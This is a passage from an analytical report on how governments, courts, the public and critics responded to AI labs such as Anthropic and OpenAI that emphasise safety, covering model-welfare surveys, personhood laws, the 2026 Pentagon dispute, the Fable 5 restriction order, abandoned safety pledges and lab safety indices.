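|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 0.04 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 0.25 | 56% | 0.54 |
| No safeguards | 21% | −0.70 | 22% | −0.60 |

The absence of safeguards roughly halved the public's support and reduced researchers' support even more. The presence of safeguards hardly changed researchers' answers and raised the public's average by only 0.21 points, which could be due to chance. People who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a responsible company would take precautions. If so, a lab gains little credit for announcing welfare measures but could lose a lot of support if people learned that it had none.

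However, participants rated an AI project, not the safeguards or the company's honesty. The scenario also told them to suppose that they believed the model had experiences, which most Americans don't believe about today's models. People who think Claude isn't conscious would hardly be scandalized by a lack of safeguards against its suffering.

In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of the researchers agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now to prevent harms and risks. The question didn't specify who was at risk. Many of those who agreed may have wanted to protect humans from AI systems with subjective experience, so the result isn't evidence of support for model welfare.

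### Legislators and personhood

American legislators have acted on the opposite concern, that somebody might treat AI as a person. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, as companies do when they own property or sue. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood, in a law (HB 720) that also denied it to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 (HB 1361) and Utah in 2024 (HB 249). Similar bills failed in Washington, South Carolina and Oklahoma.

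All three laws came before Anthropic announced its welfare programme, so they can't have been a response to it. Tennessee acted later, with SB 837 and HB 849, and became the first state to single out AI, algorithms, software and machines. Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor, wanted a clear line between man-made systems and life that God created. Michele Reneau, the House sponsor, mentioned chatbots on ballots, companies considering AI chief executives, and people who had died by suicide or formed unhealthy relationships after becoming attached to chatbots. That last concern resembles Suleyman's, but none of these reasons involves a lab's research.

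Ohio's HB 469, still pending, would declare that AI is not sentient. Three Missouri bills that would have done the same failed. The Ohio bill and two of the Missouri ones also provide that only the people who build or use an AI can be liable for the harm it does. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, said his main aim was to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI.

The Ohio bill would settle in law a question that Anthropic says it can't answer, although companies could still study it. A legislator who shares Claggett's worry might also be uneasy about Anthropic's constitution, which encourages Claude to regard its values as its own. If a model with its own values caused harm, its maker might be tempted to shift some of the blame onto it. The public seems less worried about this, since 77% of respondents in the 2024 survey thought an AI system with subjective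 experience should be accountable for its actions. No prominent politician has proposed giving AI legal rights or moral status.

### Sincerity and judgment

Unlike most criticism of AI labs, Suleyman's attack on Anthropic does not accuse the company of pretending. His argument works only if Anthropic means what it wrote and trains Claude accordingly, so a more sincere Anthropic would worry him more. Scholars of trust distinguish ability from benevolence. Suleyman doubts the company's ability to judge what is safe, and further proof of its benevolence would not reassure him. The A.V. Club's joke about imaginary friends also assumes that Anthropic is sincere.

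Others suspect the company's motives, and most of its measures cost too little to reassure them. Anthropic could address this doubt by publishing figures on how often Claude ends conversations, which would show whether the company acts on its concern for the models. It could address Suleyman's doubt with a controlled comparison of models trained with and without the passages on moral status. Publishing that comparison would be riskier because it might prove him right, and for that reason it would also do more for the company's credibility.

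## How governments have treated labs that stress safety

In 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, his administration forced the company to take two of them offline, and his commerce secretary then announced that the government trusted Anthropic. Officials gave a reason at each stage, citing a contract, a security flaw and the way Anthropic's executives behaved, and hardly ever mentioned the company's research. Officials sometimes give one reason and act on another, but some of their claims can be checked against court records and the treatment of other labs.

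### Two safety bills in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It objected to provisions including a new state agency for frontier models and penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused any harm. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

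Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report the following June recommended more transparency from developers. SB 53, which took up much of that advice, became law in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that the technology was moving too fast to wait for one.

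The two bills are a partial test of the charge of regulatory capture. Legislators softened parts of SB 1047 to meet Anthropic's objections, which supports the company's critics. But the version Anthropic ended up supporting was still strict enough that its main competitors fought it, and Anthropic also backed SB 53. Its influence was limited too, since Amodei's letter did not prevent the veto of SB 1047.

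### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. He described the technology as grown more than made, and warned of "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", a passage Albergotti (2025) quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

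Sacks was replying to Clark's essay, but the harm he described came from state legislatures. Anthropic's public support for SB 53 helped its standing in Sacramento but hurt it in Washington, because the Trump administration wanted fewer state AI laws.

Albergotti, who edits technology coverage at Semafor, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that they and Sacks had a real disagreement about whether AI would keep improving gradually or start to improve itself. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, also accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but he thought their sincerity made the company hypocritical, because a worried lab that builds AI anyway makes it look acceptable for anybody to build it.

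Sacks's attack had no visible effect on Anthropic's government business for the next four months. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon was negotiating a larger role for Claude, which gave officials a good opportunity to punish the lab for frightening people if they wanted to, but they did not take it.

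### The refusal of February 2026

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Its agreement with Anthropic always banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest history of what followed. The Pentagon knew about both bans when it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it did not treat them as a security risk.

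In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept the two bans. From December, Amodei exchanged emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He based the first argument on what Anthropic had learned from training and testing its models. The company's research gave Amodei a reason to refuse, which is the closest it came to causing the dispute.

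When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

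Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. An hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March. Anthropic had also dropped its commitment that February to pause development unilaterally, so the refusal did not show that it was becoming stricter about safety in general.

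More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In an internal memo leaked a few days later, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic for failing to support Trump, for supporting regulation and for keeping to its limits.

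Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that a manageable negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat in stages. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and he said it had demanded a role in approving military operations. It had then attacked the Pentagon through the press. Finally, one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and reports that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

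### Two courts and two causes

The Pentagon had used two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label on 8 April and ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, on 25 September.

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had been "a substantial motivating factor". She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and that nobody there had raised a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. In his own memo, Michael complained about the company's hostility in the press. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the supply chain risk designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that anyone would write this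 to a suspected saboteur. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other lab's, which left a lack of "trust" as its only remaining argument.

The appeal judges came to the opposite conclusion about the cause. In the passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints, Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but he wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." The company had campaigned for safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract and seeking a larger one. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic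 refused the term.

Both judges relied on the order of events, but that can't settle the matter because Anthropic refused the term and criticised it in the same statement on 26 February. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to apply the label and offered to withhold it if Anthropic signed. This supports Katsas's view of what triggered the label, although the dispute was already in the news by then. But Hegseth also forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, which neither the contract dispute nor the law that Lin examined could justify. That supports Lin's view of why the punishment was so severe. Most likely, the refusal caused the break and the public quarrel made it worse.

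Neither court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its safety research. Katsas said that years of advocacy had not harmed the company, and Lin thought the government had punished it for speech about the contract. The closest the government came to attacking the company's wider outlook was Hegseth's post of 27 February, in which he mocked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

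The appeal ruling may still matter for any lab that trains its models to refuse harmful requests. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. On that reading, the government could see a lab as a risk because of the same control that the lab believes makes its model safe. At the hearing in May, the majority had pointed to the uncertainty of AI itself. Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, called Claude "a fundamental black box", a description that fits every frontier model.

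Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a case for the Pentagon that does not depend on malice. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain what their tools will do.

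Anthropic drew support from people with no stake in its success and from some who had reasons to want it to fail. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The supporters were defending its right to refuse, and many might know little about its research.

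On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Both decisions, which were made under different laws, stand for now.

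### Mythos and the return to the White House

On 7 April, while the government was still fighting Anthropic in court, the company announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release and offered it to selected organisations to find flaws in their own software. It warned in a post that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*).

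Officials responded warmly. Anthropic had briefed several agencies before the announcement, and Lin's order records that Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April. According to news reports at about the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the first officials to take the danger seriously. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, he worked with the White House chief of staff to renew contact with Anthropic and helped bring about an executive order on cybersecurity.

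This is the clearest case in which a lab's warning brought it influence. Two months after Trump had called its staff "nut jobs", Anthropic was advising his administration on a danger it had been the first to describe. But the government also wanted the model. An agency that protects its own networks would want early access to the best tool for finding flaws, whatever the maker said about risk. Hegseth had admired Claude's abilities even at the meeting where he threatened the company. A lab that gave the same warning but had a weaker model would probably have had fewer meetings with officials.

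The executive order asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order expressly rejected compulsory licences and was much weaker than the binding rules Anthropic had asked for.

By restricting Mythos, Anthropic also became responsible for choosing who could have it. Around the end of May, the White House learned that Anthropic had given access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and threatened the company with export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened.

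### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told Bessent that it had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Amodei on Trump's instructions. A letter then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

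One reason officials gave was that the flaw threatened national security, and eWeek reports that the NSA had confirmed it. They also complained about Anthropic's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us*, one official said the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, and others said it had failed to "honor" the executive order. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue". Some officials who had argued for giving the company another chance felt it had let them down.

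Anthropic disputed most of this. It said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, that the flaws Amazon had found were minor, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Independent experts backed the last point in an open letter to the administration. If they were right, the flaw alone can't explain why only Anthropic's models went offline.

Several commentators suspected that the order was retaliation. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought it looked like a response to the company's refusal in February, and quoted a post in which Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". Sacks denied any connection. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" but that Anthropic had communicated just as badly in both disputes.

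The evidence that the order was revenge is weaker than it looks. The people who issued it had been repairing relations with Anthropic, while Hegseth, who had quarrelled with the company, took no part. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, which a vengeful administration would have had little reason to do. OpenAI also had to wait for permission to release its next model. The quarrel may still have mattered. Officials who already thought Anthropic arrogant may have interpreted its reply to Amazon's report uncharitably, and the company hurt its own case by enlisting a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

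Anthropic's own warnings may also have contributed. Albergotti argued that the company had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously, and that "the government was listening". Anthropic told officials in April that Mythos could do severe damage, and Amazon told them in June that people could get past the safeguards on a version of it. Officials who believed the first warning had good reason to be alarmed by the second, and Anthropic then had to persuade them that this particular flaw was trivial. None of the officials Axios quoted gave the April warning as a reason, so the argument is an inference, though a reasonable one.

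The order was a rough version of a power that Anthropic supports. In its statement that day, the company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the order outrageous but wrote that many people would be tempted to say Anthropic had got what it asked for. Verasight's poll that month found that more Americans trusted the government than trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

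### "Back on the right side"

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA rejected its first set of changes as inadequate, so it made more. The agencies approved them one by one, and the models returned on 1 July.

Personal relations improved at the same time. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, reviewed the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists and spoke repeatedly to Lutnick. A person familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that if no model could be made jailbreak-proof, the solution might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A US official later said Anthropic had come to understand that it needed to be on the government's side.

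On 1 September the news site Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi (2026) reported the remark in *Lutnick*, along with Brown's appearance with Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers on 2 September, where Brown praised one of Trump's posts about the benefits of data centres.

Lutnick cited Anthropic's compliance as his reason and did not mention the quality of its research or the accuracy of its warnings. A lab that had published nothing on safety could have earned the same praise by fixing the same flaw. His trust also involved little risk, since the government had tested Anthropic's models for almost three weeks before letting them return.

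Lutnick did not speak for the whole government. He made the remark five days after Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, and 24 days before the appeal court ruled that it had not. Hegseth celebrated the second ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". At the end of September, the Commerce Department trusted Anthropic, but the Pentagon was free to exclude it.

### Other labs and other governments

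OpenAI is the most useful comparison, because its leaders have also warned about extinction but have dealt with Washington differently. Its GPT-5.6 model was on hold when Anthropic's models returned, and the company was in daily technical talks with the administration about releasing it, according to Axios. It had not taken part in Anthropic's discussions. The delay was temporary, and by the autumn OpenAI was selling newer models. Since two very different labs both had to wait, the summer 2026 review was probably at least partly a response to what the models could do.

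The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

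Any lab that signs the code formally gets the same treatment, whatever its reputation for caution. Meta, which emphasized catastrophic risk less than its rivals did, lost the convenience of the code because it declined to sign. The labs that study loss of control did benefit indirectly, because official European practice came to cover a danger they had spent years describing. However, independent experts wrote the code, and the leaders of its safety work included Yoshua Bengio, who is worried about extinction and equally critical of the labs. The Act lets the European Commission enforce its rules on these models from August 2026.

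Britain is the most direct example of how a government's interests can coincide with a lab's research priorities. In November 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, whose staff tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of Claude in public services. It signed similar agreements with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The institute also funds a research project on keeping AI under human control, and Anthropic is among the project's supporters.

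A lab that specialised in discrimination research would have had less to offer the renamed institute than one that studied dangerous capabilities. The subject of a lab's research can therefore affect its access to a government. But the British agreements went to three labs with quite different public images, so expertise and powerful models seem to have mattered more than a reputation for stressing danger.

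| Dealings | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
| Pentagon, from February 2026 | Excluded as a supply chain risk | New agreement |
| US review of new models, summer 2026 | Two models offline for 20 days | GPT-5.6 held back before release |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed |
| British government, 2025 | Agreement in February | Agreement in July |

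Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences differ sharply only in the second row, where Anthropic refused a contract term and OpenAI reached a deal. They differ somewhat in the third, because losing a model that customers already use is worse than releasing one late.

California treated Anthropic as a supplier as well as a subject of regulation. In late June 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline, Newsom announced a partnership to use the company's AI in state government. Chakraborty (2026), in *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*, described it as part of Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government. Newsom, one of Trump's most prominent opponents, may have welcomed a company that Trump had attacked. But he had also vetoed the first safety bill that Anthropic supported, so he did not consistently support its views on risk.

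### Influence, restriction, and what caused them

Stressing safety brought Anthropic both influence and restriction. The company changed the wording of SB 1047, received a sympathetic hearing at the White House in April 2026, and saw several governments take up concerns it had long promoted. It also attracted Sacks's hostility, and its warnings about Mythos probably made the June order more likely.

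The most damaging measure, the Pentagon's label, was instead a response to Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract. Anthropic refused because of its concern for safety, but the Pentagon had tolerated that concern as long as it didn't limit what commanders could do. Governments seem to tolerate a great deal of alarming talk and research, but become hostile when a company tries to enforce its conclusions on them.

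A lab can also become isolated within its own industry. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Google and OpenAI signed it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, noted that Anthropic was nevertheless the world's most valuable start-up. Poor relations with the government and other companies had evidently not driven investors away, although Anthropic's position might have been even stronger with better relations.

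No official cited model welfare research when explaining a decision. Trump's use of "woke" and Hegseth's sneer at effective altruism show contempt for the company's culture, and its model welfare work may have fed that contempt. Officials almost never cited research on human extinction either. When Sacks objected to fear-mongering, he meant speeches, essays and lobbying.

Nearly all the American evidence comes from one company's dealings with one administration, in which a few people made most of the decisions. Partisanship may explain some of what looks like a reaction to safety. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that in October the industry had a warm welcome at the White House while preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. If Democratic committees treat Anthropic well for the same warnings and the same refusal that angered Trump's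 officials, the hostility of 2026 will look more like partisanship than a response to safety work. If they restrict it too, Albergotti's explanation will look more plausible, because officials of both parties will have believed what the company said.

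## When a lab's conduct departs from its stated priorities

Safety researchers know the labs' research far better than officials do, and many want the labs to do more of it. When these researchers have turned against a lab, it has usually been because the lab broke a promise about safety or seemed to act against its own warnings.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI could have used that computing power to train and run the products it sells, so the promise looked like credible evidence of its commitment to the research.

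Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept its promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised share. The promise was also loosely worded. It didn't explain how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and because it covered a fixed amount, it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold, the promise would have covered only 2% of the new total.

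Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Within weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work, which suggests he had lost faith in OpenAI's willingness to fund the research, rather than in the research itself.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

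Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that dangerous abilities had proved hard to measure, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not implement some of the planned protections. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

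The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own commitments, which include publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but it also had competitors when it made its original promise in 2023, and it could have made the same argument then. Anyone who trusted the company more because of that promise now has a reason to trust its next one less.

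According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in summer 2026, they made it conditional on several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company promised to stop first.

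### Two resignations and a call to leave

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quoted him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon said both labs cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

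In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, he described Anthropic as a company that understood the stakes but was "locked in a race" because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He did not accuse it of pretence. If he is right, more research on extinction risk would not change Anthropic's behaviour, since its leaders already accept the danger and treat it as a reason to compete.

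Amodei publicly affirmed Coxon's concerns. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, suggested he had little choice, because a draft of the company's share prospectus already described the same dangers. But Amodei had given similar warnings for years, so he may simply have agreed with Coxon. City AM reported that he and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who had backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI.

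By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Outsiders depend on the safety reports to judge OpenAI's models, so his complaint may damage its credibility more than one from a researcher elsewhere in the company. But it is one person's judgment of the culture, which is much harder to check than a failure to provide a promised share of computing power.

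On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two years earlier, Leike had left one frontier lab in disappointment and joined another, but Bengio was urging people like him to leave all of them. Anthropic's defence, set out in Claude's constitution, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Bengio's advice would hurt labs most where their research is strongest, because the people most likely to follow it are the ones whose work makes a lab's safety claims believable.

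Resignations are a biased sample of staff opinion, because employees who are satisfied with a lab's conduct stay and have no reason to announce it. Resigning does require a sacrifice, though. Coxon gave up his job shortly before the company went public, although he may have kept any shares he had already earned.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to court investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

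The signatories include people who had spent years attacking each other. Nate Soares, who argued in a Harvard lecture that AI will probably kill everyone, signed it. So did Émile Torres, who had helped coin the term TESCREAL to criticise people with beliefs like Soares's. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's AI ethics team, appears alongside Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

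Some signatories had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts the open-weight models that Anthropic had declined to defend in July.

The statement's wording also helped people with opposite views to sign it. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules that are too weak for Soares or too strong for Verdon. As Constantin reported, the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the lobbying charge referred to an attempt to weaken safety bills, which an accelerationist would hardly object to.

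Anthropic's own prospectus strongly supports the charge that the company is racing towards self-improving AI. Anthropic did change its pledges, but the charge that it did so quietly is unfair, since it announced the new policy and gave its reasons. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic got SB 1047 softened and still didn't endorse it, but it later supported laws in three states. In October 2026 the press learned that it had been privately showing lawmakers its own bill. Lansing described a provision letting the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, and took the high threshold as a sign that Anthropic wanted to keep control of regulation.

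Amodei had already answered a similar charge, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). When Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked on social media why anybody should trust Anthropic after the leak of the bill, Amodei replied that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a lab that builds AI responsibly raises standards for the others. The February decision is awkward for this defence because the other labs, instead of following Anthropic's example on pausing, weakened their pledges too.

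The statement had no visible effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever.

### Scoring the labs

Audits are a fairer way to compare promises with conduct than resignations and open letters, which come from people who are already angry, because audits apply the same questions to every company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

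Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple 4. The average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average there as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the scores they report, because just five companies met any of the three indicators, and three of those met two.

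OpenAI thus ranked first in the study, seven months after it closed the Superalignment team. OpenAI had not made its promise of computing power to the White House, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. OpenAI failed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams, but so did every company except Google and Inflection. Because the study measured whether companies published evidence of keeping vague promises, a lab could score well while breaking a precise promise.

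The Future of Life Institute's index allows for more judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using questionnaire answers and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows five of the companies. The last row is calculated from the published letter grades, excluding existential safety and information sharing, the two areas where engagement with extreme risk counts most directly.

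| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Average of the other four areas | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

### Does the scoring favour labs that stress extreme risk?

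The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index deliberately gives existential safety its own area because the institute considers the subject urgent, though it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. A separate indicator covers openness about extreme risks. The evidence the institute collected for it in the previous edition included Amodei's warnings and the signatures of Anthropic's leaders on the 2023 extinction statement (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A lab can therefore earn some credit just by talking about catastrophic risks.

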